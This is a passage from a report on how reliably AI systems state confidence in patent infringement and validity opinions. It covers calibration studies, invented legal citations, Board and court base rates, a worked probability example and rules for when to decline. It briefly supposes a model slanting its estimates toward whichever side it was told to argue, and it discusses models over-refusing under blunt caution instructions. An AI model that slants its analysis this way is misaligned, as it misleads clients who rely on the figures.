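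Running a model repeatedly cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. A system that reads "integrally attached" too narrowly in one run may well do so in all 12. In the initial test, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in every run on 28 of 30 statements, and six of those 28 answers were wrong.

Changing the request can expose some of these errors. When the request stayed identical, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 29 of 30 statements, and 24 of those 29 answers were right. When the format varied, it gave the same answer every time on 23 statements, and 22 of those answers were right. The other three models showed no such improvement, and 30 statements are too few to be conclusive. Varying the request is still the more demanding test, because repeating an identical prompt mostly measures the software's randomness.

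The format can also change the answers themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 11 points when it answered the target question last of 17 instead of first. A claim chart also has many rows, so a provider should test whether row order affects the results.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of these calibration studies, published in May 2026. They prompted 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

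One of the six question sets came from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. After cleaning, it had only 86 questions, and they were logic puzzles with no law in them, such as scheduling students' reports under a list of conditions. The results are still worrying, because a reader who saw only the stated confidence figures would have trusted GPT-4o slightly more than OpenAI's newer o3, which was far more accurate. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 86%, and it was right 36% of the time, while o3's was 82%, and it was right 97% of the time.

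Models marketed for reasoning overstated their accuracy on the LSAT puzzles by an average of 11 points, compared with 37 for the chat models. But the label was a poor guide to any particular model's calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 counted as reasoning models and were overconfident by 39 and 26 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model and was almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration depended more on whether a model could solve the puzzles. The four models that got at least 95% right were well calibrated or underconfident, and the other seven were overconfident by 26 to 55 points.

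To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by much less than it should have. For guesses within one year, they stated an average of 34% when the true chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when the true chance was 92%.

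The same pattern would cause trouble in patent work. Clients usually pay for opinions on hard questions, such as a disputed term or a near-equivalent part, rather than easy ones, such as a table with no drawer. Even the best models were often wrong in the validity and Board-ruling tests described earlier.

### Evidence from contract law and court records

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) wrote 60 short cases on Indian contract law and asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 4 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in 9, and Meta AI in 19.

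All three did worst on the ten cases about specific relief, where a 2018 amendment had changed the law. ChatGPT got 70% of these right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. John and colleagues suspect that older judgments, which are far more numerous, outweigh the new rule in the training data, but they could not look inside the models to confirm this. Patent clients face a similar risk, because a model trained on many opinions from before *Halo* could confidently apply the old test for enhanced damages.

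These counts do not measure calibration, because they do not show how often each system was confident and right. The prompt also told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which probably raised their confidence. Some companies give their AI legal assistants similar instructions, which may raise those assistants' confidence too.

Legal forecasts can be reliable at high confidence when a model learns from real outcomes. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model from the records of 102,721 US civil cases. It uses a language model to extract facts from each filing, then compares the case with similar earlier ones to estimate the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. The outcome it rated most likely was correct 61% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss a probability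 above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. The highly confident civil lawyers in the litigator study were much less reliable, although they were forecasting whether they would meet their own goals, and in different cases.

Intellectual property was among the least predictable areas, so such a model will probably give a patent client few forecasts above 90%. A "plaintiff loss" also includes dismissals on procedural grounds, which don't determine whether a product infringes. The model also needs filings from a lawsuit, but a company seeking clearance before launch usually has none.

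### Invented and unsupported authorities

A citation also makes a conclusion look more certain, so a false citation is a form of overconfidence even when the system gives no confidence score. According to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. Legal research companies responded with tools that search a legal database before answering, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such tools and, Demir reports, found that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

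Newer models invent fewer cases than the first ones did, but progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired a real reference with the wrong case name, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking a draft takes longer even when the error rate is lower.

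A citation can be real and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90% of its citations correct, and the worst got 23%. In October 2026, a public tracker cited by Demir listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which a real authority was cited for something it did not support.

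Error rates also depend on the type of authority and the model. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports false references for 67% of precedents but 15% of statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that when citing Thai law from memory, 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations, while some small open models invented about a fifth or more of theirs. A low error rate for statutes would therefore be weak evidence that the citations in a patent opinion are reliable, because patent opinions rely heavily on court decisions.

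Software can check whether a case exists far more easily than whether it supports an argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the link between each claim and its authority, including the jurisdiction, date and forum. Patent opinions add another link to test, because a claim chart can cite a real paragraph that does not disclose the patent claim element it is cited for.

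AI can help check legal briefs for errors. In Liu and colleagues' test on excerpts from briefs, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of the planted errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false.

### Why models overstate their confidence

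Part of the problem comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by a few points, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 0.16 on average when the tuned models also used a chat format. Qwen3 4B, for example, went from 68% to 73% accuracy while its ECE went from 0.04 to 0.24. Terranova and colleagues agree that instruction tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities, but they found that it improves the calibration of stated confidence, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it harms both.

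The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers showed each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the model's own turn of the conversation and once in the user's. Confidence was higher for the model's own answer by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how they measured it. The effect varied widely between models. When confidence was measured as a percentage, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but under 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

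An easy way to improve calibration may be to paste a finished opinion into a new chat as somebody else's draft and ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting answers this way improved calibration, but their test probably overstates the benefit. They asked for confidence in all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. A provider should check that the new confidence figures are also higher for good opinions than for bad ones.

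Kumaran's experiment raises doubts about what a model's stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran then statistically removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

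If patent systems behave the same way, asking a model whether it stands by its conclusion is a poor check on its stated 90% confidence. Both answers may come from the same internal state, so they would tend to agree even when the conclusion is wrong. A fresh reading of the claim, or a comparison with past results, gives more independent evidence.

Models can become more overconfident during long tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success after each step of a software repair. Every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. An infringement analysis also has many steps, and a system may report higher confidence after completing 20 rows of a claim chart,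 even if it hasn't resolved the row that decides the case.

### The missing patent test

No published study appears to compare an AI system's confidence in infringement or validity conclusions with what courts or patent offices later decided. The nearest patent work includes *PEDANTIC* (2025), a dataset for examining whether the scope of patent claims is clear enough. Unclear scope, known as indefiniteness, is only one of several grounds for invalidity. Legal AI research in general has paid little attention to calibration. The benchmarks surveyed in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly score accuracy or similarity to a reference answer.

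Measuring how well AI confidence matches accuracy in legal tasks is difficult partly because it is hard to find a right answer to compare with. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how models interpret contracts, discusses the objection that nobody can calibrate a model on legal interpretation without an outside benchmark. A ruling provides that benchmark for estimates of outcome probability, but many disputes settle without one, and most products that a company clears never lead to a dispute.

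Models are probably overconfident about patents too, since they were overconfident on hard questions in several kinds of test and nothing about patent claims makes them easier. Those tests don't show how large the error would be for patents, because its size varied greatly with the model, the question set and the way of asking. Training a model to be calibrated in one subject may not make it calibrated in another. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B trained to be calibrated on mathematics was well calibrated on new mathematics problems but remained poorly calibrated on factual questions.

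Most of these tests also differ from a patent forecast. A logic puzzle has one right answer, so an ideal model would be almost 100% sure of it, but even an ideal patent system would give 55% for some claims because judges could go either way. The life-span test is closer to a patent forecast, since nobody can know exactly when a person will die. Reasoning models did well on it, giving 53.5% on average when the true chance was 54.2%, while chat models gave 66.5% when it was 52.8%. However, several of the reasoning models appeared to have memorized the correct probabilities from official life tables, and no such table exists for how judges will read "integrally attached".

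A client who reads that an AI system is "90% confident" in an infringement conclusion therefore has good reason to assume the true figure is lower, but no published evidence shows whether it is closer to 80% or 60%.

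## How to turn claim elements and defences into one probability

An AI system that reports only "90% confident" gives an attorney nothing to check. If the system instead estimates each part of the question and calculates the answer from those estimates, an attorney who disagrees with one of them can change it and see the effect. The calculation has six steps:

1. Start from base rates, meaning how often patent owners and challengers win comparable disputes.
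2. For each claim element, estimate the chance that a court would find it in the product, literally or by an equivalent.
3. If a term has more than one plausible reading, give each reading a probability and repeat step 2 under each.
4. Under each reading, estimate the chance that the claim would survive a validity challenge.
5. Multiply the probabilities within each reading, then add the results.
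6. Adjust for patents, prior art and facts that the system did not search for or does not know.

The result is the chance that the company would be liable if the patent owner sued and the case ran to judgment. The chance of being sued is a separate estimate.

### How often challenges succeed at the Board

A company that wants the Board to cancel a patent files a petition, and the patent office first decides whether to open a trial, a step called institution. In 2025 the office began issuing many discretionary denials, which are refusals for reasons other than the strength of the prior art. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* explains that one new ground, the parties' "settled expectations", protects patents that have been in force for longer. The institution rate fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third. According to IPWatchdog's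 *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026), the office said it wanted to make sure the Board could keep up with its other appeals.

USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) covers October 2025 to June 2026. The director denied 407 of 681 petitions (60%) on discretionary grounds. Of the 416 petitions that the office judged on the merits or other considerations, it granted 314 (75%). Overall, 38% of petitions led to a trial, compared with 66% to 68% in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The rate ranged from 34% for electrical and computer patents to 52% for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals.

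Challengers who get a trial usually invalidate at least some patent claims, but this has become less common. The table shows fiscal 2025 results from JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*, the next six months from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026), and a later law firm count from Klodowski, Aggarwal and colleagues' *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions* (2026).

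| Final decisions issued | Number | No claims survived | Some survived | All survived | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 387 | 65% | 19% | 16% | JD Supra |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 244 | 61% | 19% | 20% | USPTO |
| June and July 2026 | 72 | 47% | 19% | 33% | Klodowski and colleagues |

These percentages apply only to petitions that reached a final decision. In the six months to March 2026, the Board found every claim at issue unpatentable in 149 cases. That was 61% of its final decisions but only 17% of the 875 petitions that ended in the period, because the office refused 52% of them and the parties settled others. If a company has not yet filed a petition, a system that puts its chance of canceling a patent at 61% is wrongly leaving out the petitions that were refused or settled.

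The 17% figure is no better as an estimate of how many patents are invalid, because a discretionary denial doesn't decide whether the prior art invalidates the patent. The company can usually still raise that prior art in court, where the burden of proof is higher.

A decision by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board may not be final, because the losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit. *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for June and July 2026* (Klodowski, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court upheld the Board on every issue in five of eight opinions in June 2026, but eight opinions are too few for a base rate.

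The institution rate is rising again. Unified Patents, a company that itself challenges patents, puts it at 57% for July to September 2026, with 29 discretionary denials compared with 245 a year earlier. But the office made only 96 institution decisions in those three months, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* reports that the patent office's director, John Squires, told the Senate that Board judges would soon resume deciding the merits of petitions. Unified Patents says he will keep the power of discretionary denial.

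A model that learned its base rates from 2022 to 2024 data would have overestimated a challenger's chances in early 2026 by about 30 points. The system should therefore look up the current rate, state its date, and check for new rules. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* describes a 2025 proposal that would require a challenger to give up its novelty and obviousness defenses in every other forum before using the Board. If it became law, the system could no longer count the Board and the court as two chances to invalidate the same patent on those grounds.

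Many challengers have switched from Board petitions to reexamination, in which an examiner reviews an issued patent again. In the third quarter of 2026, they filed 198 reexamination requests and 106 Board petitions. The patent office agrees to most requests, but a reexamined patent may survive, so the rate at which the office agrees can't be used as an invalidity rate.

### How often patent owners win in court

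Court figures are less detailed. Patexia's *Patent Litigation Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 15,684 cases that companies and other owners filed between July 2020 and June 2025 and that ended by December 2025. Judges dismissed 82.5% of them, often after a settlement, and only 8.1% ended in a judgment. Plaintiffs won 47% of the 1,270 judgments and defendants won 37%. Most of the rest were settlements or agreed dismissals recorded as judgments. Plaintiffs won 56% of the judgments that had a winner.

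Jury trials look similar. Winstead's *The Year in Review* (2025) reports that patent owners won on every issue in about 46% of the 67 patent verdicts in 2024, challengers won in about 29%, and the rest were mixed. Individual courts can differ from the average. Alan Albright, a Texas judge whose court attracted many patent owners, oversaw more than 50 patent trials before leaving the bench in 2026. Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* reports that patent owners and challengers each won about half, which surprised many attorneys.

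None of these counts separates infringement from validity, and no count for 2025 or 2026 appears to. An accused company can win on either ground, so the 56% figure can be used to check the final liability estimate, but not the estimates that go into it. Counting invalidity findings across all lawsuits would not fill the gap. LexisNexis (2024) notes that such findings are uncommon in district court, but this is mainly because few cases reach a ruling on validity.

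### Why litigated cases are not typical

Patent owners choose whom to sue. Suppose 1,000 products come close enough to a patent to need an opinion, and 100 of them infringe. Owners sue over 60 of the infringing products and 20 of the others, and the courts decide every case correctly. Owners then win 75% of the 80 lawsuits, although only 10% of the 1,000 products infringe. When an engineer asks about a new product, the relevant group is all 1,000 products, but the published statistics cover only the 80 that led to lawsuits.

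Settlements distort the figures further. If both sides can see who will win, they have good reason to settle and save the legal fees, so trials tend to involve close questions. You would therefore expect win rates near 50% whether infringement is common or rare.

The Board's final decisions also cover a selected group of patents. The office opens a trial only if the challenger shows a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, so the patents that reach a final decision already looked vulnerable.

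A base rate is still useful because forecasts by both models and lawyers stray too far from it. In the litigator study described earlier, the success rates of the most confident civil lawyers and the pessimistic group differed by only about 28% as much as their forecasts did. Suppose an AI system is equally bad at telling strong cases from weak ones and puts the chance of liability at 90% where the base rate is 56%. Keeping 28% of the 34-point difference gives about 65%. A provider would need to estimate the right fraction from its own system's record.

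### A worked example

Suppose a patent claims a coffee machine with four elements: a water tank, a pump, a heater, and a filter "within the tank". The client's machine clearly has a tank, a pump and a heater, and the system gives each a 0.98 chance of meeting its element. Its filter clips into the tank's lid, which counts as "within the tank" on a broad reading, but not on a narrow reading that requires the filter to sit in the water.

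The system gives the broad reading a 0.6 chance and the narrow one 0.4. The lid filter has a 0.95 chance of meeting the element on the broad reading and a 0.15 chance on the narrow one, mostly from the possibility that a court might find it equivalent. An older machine also had a filter in its lid, which threatens the claim on the broad reading. The system therefore gives the claim a 0.55 chance of surviving a validity challenge on that reading and 0.80 on the narrow one.

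| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Court adopts this reading | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Tank, pump and heater all meet the claim (0.98³) | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Filter meets the claim | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Product infringes | 0.894 | 0.141 |
| Claim survives a validity challenge | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Company is liable on this reading | 0.492 | 0.113 |

The last step weights each reading by its probability:

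P(liable) = Σ P(reading) × P(infringes, given the reading) × P(claim survives, given the reading)

This gives (0.6 × 0.492) + (0.4 × 0.113) = 0.34. The chance of infringement alone is (0.6 × 0.894) + (0.4 × 0.141) = 0.59.

### Why multiplying the totals gives the wrong answer

A simpler system might estimate infringement and validity separately and then multiply. The claim's overall chance of surviving is (0.6 × 0.55) + (0.4 × 0.80) = 0.65, and multiplying that by the 0.593 chance of infringement gives 0.39. This is about 5 points too high because claim construction affects both questions. If the company infringes, there is a 90% chance that the court has adopted the broad reading, under which the claim is less likely to survive. The claim's chance of surviving if the company infringes is therefore 0.57, not 0.65.

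The gap can be much wider. If the older machine were a closer match, the claim might have a 0.20 chance of surviving on the broad reading and a 0.95 chance on the narrow one. The correct chance of liability would then be 0.16, but multiplying the totals would give 0.30.

Two other shortcuts cause larger errors in the original example. A system that adopts only the likelier reading reports 0.49. A system that uses the narrow reading to argue non-infringement and the broad reading to argue invalidity reports 0.141 × 0.55, or about 0.08. No court could combine the readings this way, but an AI system could easily do so if it writes the infringement and validity sections in separate runs.

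The calculation also assumes that errors about the tank, pump and heater are unrelated. This hardly matters here, since the chance that all three meet the claim must be between 0.94 and 0.98, but it matters a great deal for long claims. With 15 elements at 0.95 each, multiplying gives 46%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. If all 15 estimates rely on the same engineering drawing, they will probably be right or wrong together, and multiplying them makes the product seem much less likely to meet the claim than it is. Koomullil makes the same objection to AI tools that combine confidence scores by multiplying them. A system should group the elements that depend on the same document or fact, and estimate each group as a whole.

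### Which estimates matter most

The system can find out which estimates deserve more work by changing them one at a time. The table shows the results of raising and lowering each estimate by 10 percentage points, with increases capped at 1.00.

| Estimate | Range tried | Chance of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim survives, broad reading | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Court adopts the broad reading | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
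| Filter meets the claim, narrow reading | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Filter meets the claim, broad reading | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Heater meets the claim | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Claim survives, narrow reading | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

An attorney with a day to spare should spend it on prior art against the broad reading of the claim. Work on the claim's validity under the narrow reading would barely change the overall probability, because the product probably doesn't infringe under that reading.

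A 10-point error is more plausible in an estimate of how a judge will read "within the tank" than in an estimate of where the heater is, which anyone can check by looking inside the machine. Once a judge rules on the term, the chance of liability becomes 0.49 or 0.11, depending on the ruling. A client who can postpone an expensive commitment until then may want to do so.

The client can also change the product. If the engineers moved the filter to the spout, the chance that the product meets the filter element might fall to 0.10 on the broad reading and 0.05 on the narrow one. The chance of liability would then be about 5%, a bigger improvement than any research in the table could produce.

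Errors are most dangerous when they all favor the same side. If the filter, construction and validity estimates all move 10 points in the patent owner's favor, or as far as they can, the chance of liability rises to 0.49. If they all move the other way, it falls to 0.20. A model that leans toward whichever side it was told to argue could produce this kind of error, and the final "34%" would look just as precise.

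### Adjusting for what the search missed

The 0.34 figure covers one known patent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the search missed another patent covering the machine, and a 50% chance that the company would be liable under it. This adds an independent 5% risk, so the chance of liability under at least one patent is 1 − (0.66 × 0.95) = 0.37. Given the search failures described earlier, 10% may be too low for an AI system working alone. If the chance of a missed patent is 30%, the total is 0.44.

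Missed prior art has the opposite effect. If there is a 20% chance that a fuller search would find a document that cuts the claim's chance of survival on the broad reading from 0.55 to 0.10, the average chance of survival on that reading falls to 0.46. The chance of liability under the known patent then falls from 0.34 to 0.29. The company can count on this benefit only if it would pay for the search, as most companies facing a large lawsuit would.

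The system should make each adjustment only once. Companies that fight a case to judgment have usually searched hard for prior art, so a base rate from those cases already reflects much of what such searches find. If the system started from that rate and then discounted it for prior art it hadn't found, it would count the same possibility twice.

### When the answer depends on who decides

Some uncertainty would remain even if the system had every document. Two competent examiners or judges can read the same prior art and disagree about whether combining it would have been obvious. Usually only one of them decides the case, so nobody learns how the other would have decided it.

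Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, tried to fill in the missing answers by simulation. They had a language model play 14 patent examiners, who each examined the same 100 applications from Board appeals, for a total of 1,400 decisions. Each examiner had a profile of five numbers: strictness, how broadly to read claims, how much evidence to require before combining prior art, seniority, and technical specialization.

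The most lenient type of examiner allowed an application or asked for amendments 99.5% of the time, compared with 42% for neutral examiners and 7% for the strictest type. Making neutral examiners strict, with nothing else changed, cut the rate to 8%, while changing any of the other four traits instead moved it by less than 7 points.

Those numbers are weak evidence of how much real examiners differ. The instructions for strict examiners were to resolve doubts by rejecting the application, which determined the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how closely the model followed them.

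The examiners disagreed most about obviousness, where disagreement reached 71% of its possible maximum, compared with 37% at the stage that checks whether the patent's description supports the claims. This fits the legal test, which leaves obviousness largely to judgment. But one of the five traits acts directly on the obviousness stage, and 90 of the 100 cases involved obviousness, so the study's design probably contributed to the disagreement.

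Jang and colleagues also report that at least one simulated examiner agreed with the Board in 99 of the 100 cases. They acknowledge that this is a weak test. If one examiner always rejected and another never did, one of them would agree with the Board in every case. When the Board had reversed a rejection, only 43% of the simulated examiners agreed with it.

Nobody has validated the simulation against human experts. Two AI models graded whether each examiner's reasoning was coherent, but coherent reasoning can still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the decisions, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70%.

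A provider should not turn a vote of simulated examiners into a probability. If 10 of the 14 reject a claim, that doesn't mean the chance of rejection is 71%, because the researchers chose the profiles to cover the extremes rather than to match the mix of examiners at the patent office. The simulation is more useful for finding the issue a decision depends on. If the profiles all agree about novelty but split on obviousness, an attorney knows to focus on obviousness.

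In the coffee machine example, the 0.55 chance that the claim survives on the broad reading already accounts for differences between judges. Perhaps half the judges who might get the case would give the claim a 0.75 chance and the other half 0.35. The system should use the average until the judge is known. The chance of liability then becomes 0.45 or 0.23, and the system should update its answer.

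A jury that favors the patent owner on validity may also favor it on infringement, but the calculation treats the two findings as independent. Even with the strongest possible positive correlation between them, the chance of liability would rise by only about 5 percentage points.

### What a formal proof certifies

Software can check the calculation itself, as Koomullil's pipeline does with Lean 4, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. The Lean part takes the language model's match score for each claim element, arranges the elements in a graph that shows which depend on others, and calculates a weighted "coverage" score from 0 to 100 for the whole claim.

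Lean has verified that the example graph contains no circular dependencies, that the coverage score can't fall outside its range, and that the score equals the weighted average its formula defines. For freedom to operate, competing claim constructions and the doctrine of equivalents, which are closest to a client's question, the paper gives only informal proofs that the methods work, although Lean would check each certificate they produced. The pipeline also has to screen certificates for the Lean command "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unfinished proof.

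A verified coverage score is not a probability of infringement. Suppose a claim has 20 equally weighted elements, and the product fully matches 19 of them and lacks one that no other element depends on. The weighted average is 95%, but the product does not literally infringe. Koomullil tested the pipeline on an invented memory-module claim that no court has considered, so there is no evidence yet on how its scores compare with rulings.

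Formal checking could help most with large jobs. If an opinion covers 40 claims with several disputed terms, an AI system could mistakenly use one reading of a term for infringement and another for validity. A checker could reject any calculation that did this. A spreadsheet is enough for one claim with two readings.

Lean can't check whether the formula suits the legal question. It would confirm that 0.593 × 0.65 is about 0.39, even though the calculation wrongly treats infringement and validity as independent. It also can't check whether the inputs are right. Suppose the language model misreads the patent as requiring the filter to touch the water even on the broad reading, so it scores the lid filter at 0.15 instead of 0.95. The chance of liability drops from 34% to 9%, but Lean still accepts the proof.

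## When the system should decline to give a conclusion

The calculation for the coffee machine produces a percentage even when its inputs are guesses. A system therefore needs a rule for when to withhold the percentage and ask, search or refer the question instead. By default, most models tend to answer questions they should decline, and a blunt instruction to be careful often makes them decline too many.

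### Five grounds for declining

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions that a model should not answer outright into six groups, including those with a false premise, those whose answer has changed since the model's training, and those that leave out a necessary detail. For a patent opinion, it is more useful to sort questions by what the client should get instead of a conclusion.

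| Ground | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing product facts | The brochure doesn't say how often the speed display updates | Ask for the fact |
| Incomplete search | The database had no Japanese patents | Search further, and until then give conclusions only on the patents it has read |
| Unsettled law | A proposed rule would limit who can challenge a patent at the Board | Answer conditionally, with and without the rule |
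| Wrong jurisdiction | The product will also sell in Germany, but nobody has tested the system on German law | Answer the US question and refer the German one |
| Unreliable analysis | Repeated runs disagree about whether the product meets an element | Refer to an attorney, with the work so far |

Kirichenko and colleagues count a partial answer as abstention, and most of the responses in the table are partial answers.

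A client can use a reliable estimate of 55%, so the system should not decline to give a conclusion just because the question is close. It has reason to decline if running it again might produce 80%.

Unsettled law is the reason for declining that is hardest to distinguish from a close question. A question is close when judges have read similar terms in different ways, and the system can then estimate how the next judge will read the term at issue. If no court has ruled on anything similar, the system has little to base a percentage on, so it should give the conclusion under each possible ruling and say that it can't estimate which ruling is more likely.

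Human advisers face the jurisdiction problem too. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an injured person asking friends about the deadline for filing a claim. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". One who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer. A corporate lawyer who handles mergers and isn't licensed there may break professional rules by answering. An AI system has no license anywhere, so the practical test is whether anyone has checked its accuracy on that country's law.

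### Asking for missing facts

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice missing facts in claims for unemployment benefits. Its 250 questions were based on Colorado law and the state's staff training materials, and 56% of them left out at least one fact needed for the decision. The four systems tested had the relevant legal materials, but on average they correctly declined to decide in only 15% of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the applicant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

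Small gaps were the hardest to notice. GPT 5.2 declined to give a conclusion in 70% of the cases with four missing facts, but Sonnet 4.5 declined in only 7% of the cases with one missing fact. A client who supplies nearly all the facts may therefore be at more risk of a false conclusion than one who supplies almost none.

Telling the models to answer "inconclusive" when a critical fact was missing made them more accurate on incomplete cases but less accurate on complete ones. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases and fell from 85% to 68% on complete cases. Afane and colleagues did better by dividing the work among three agents. The first lists every requirement in the law. The second marks each one as met, quoting the fact that meets it, or as unaddressed. The third checks both and decides whether an unaddressed requirement could change the outcome. This method scored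 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When one agent did all three jobs, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 75%.

A patent claim is already a list of requirements, so the first step should be easier for infringement than for benefits. The other steps may be harder. Afane and colleagues deleted facts cleanly from complete cases, and they acknowledge that real gaps are messier. An engineer's description often mentions a feature vaguely instead of omitting it.

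The system should ask only about facts that could change the conclusion. If a product clearly has no GPS receiver or equivalent, it does not infringe the speedometer claim, so the system doesn't need to ask how often its display updates. If a fact matters and the client can't supply it yet, the system can give a conclusion for each possibility. It might put the chance of infringement at 85% if the display updates while the car is moving and at 10% if it updates only when the driver starts the engine.

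### When the search is incomplete

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) simulated incomplete searches for questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They removed the passage that answered each question, along with related passages, and gave the model ten others. In these cases, they ranked declining to answer above any attempt, even a correct one. This rule is sensible for legal work because a reader can't tell a lucky guess from a supported answer.

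The rule that a system should decline when information is missing depends on the system detecting the gap. It can detect that no passage states the sentence a court imposed, but not that a freedom-to-operate search missed a patent. For patent searches, it has to rely on how often its searches have missed patents in tests. If that rate is high, it should give conclusions only on the patents it found and decline to say that the product is clear of infringement.

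### How sure the system has to be

Suppose that referring a question to an attorney costs one unit, and that a wrong answer costs k units. If the system's answer has a chance p of being right, answering costs k × (1 − p) on average. Answering is cheaper than referring when

k × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/k

If an error costs five times as much as a referral, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.80. If an error costs ten times as much, the threshold is 0.90. If it costs no more than twice as much, the threshold is at most 0.50, and the system should always give the more likely answer to a yes-or-no question.

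The formula assumes that the attorney is never wrong. If the attorney is wrong with probability e, a referral costs 1 + k × e on average, and the threshold drops to 1 − 1/k − e. With k at 10, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80 if the attorney is wrong 10% of the time.

The 0.80 threshold applies to statements that the reader will treat as settled, such as "this paragraph discloses the filter" or "you can discard this patent". This includes the statements about documents and facts that a forecast is based on, but not the forecast itself. The coffee machine's maker had a 66% chance of avoiding liability under the known patent. The system should report that figure even though it is below 0.80, because the client can decide what to do with a 66% chance.

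The threshold also works only if p is the real chance of being right. Suppose k is 5 and the answers a system labels 80% are right only 65% of the time. Each one then costs 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 units on average, so the client would do better to refer them all.

### Who should decide what an error costs

Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should set the trade-off between errors and referrals, not the vendor. The vendor doesn't know what the client's product is worth, and its own liability gives it a reason to set k too high. Within a company, patent counsel should set k before the analysis runs, because a manager who has already seen a favorable answer has a reason to lower k.

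The right k depends on what happens after the system gives its conclusion. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen 300 patents, and an attorney charges $500 to review each one. Keeping a harmless patent on the list wastes $500, the same as a referral. Discarding a dangerous one might cost only $5,000 on average, because most owners never sue and a later review may catch the mistake. For discarding, k is therefore 10, so the system should discard a patent only when it is more than 90% sure the patent is harmless, and keep the rest.

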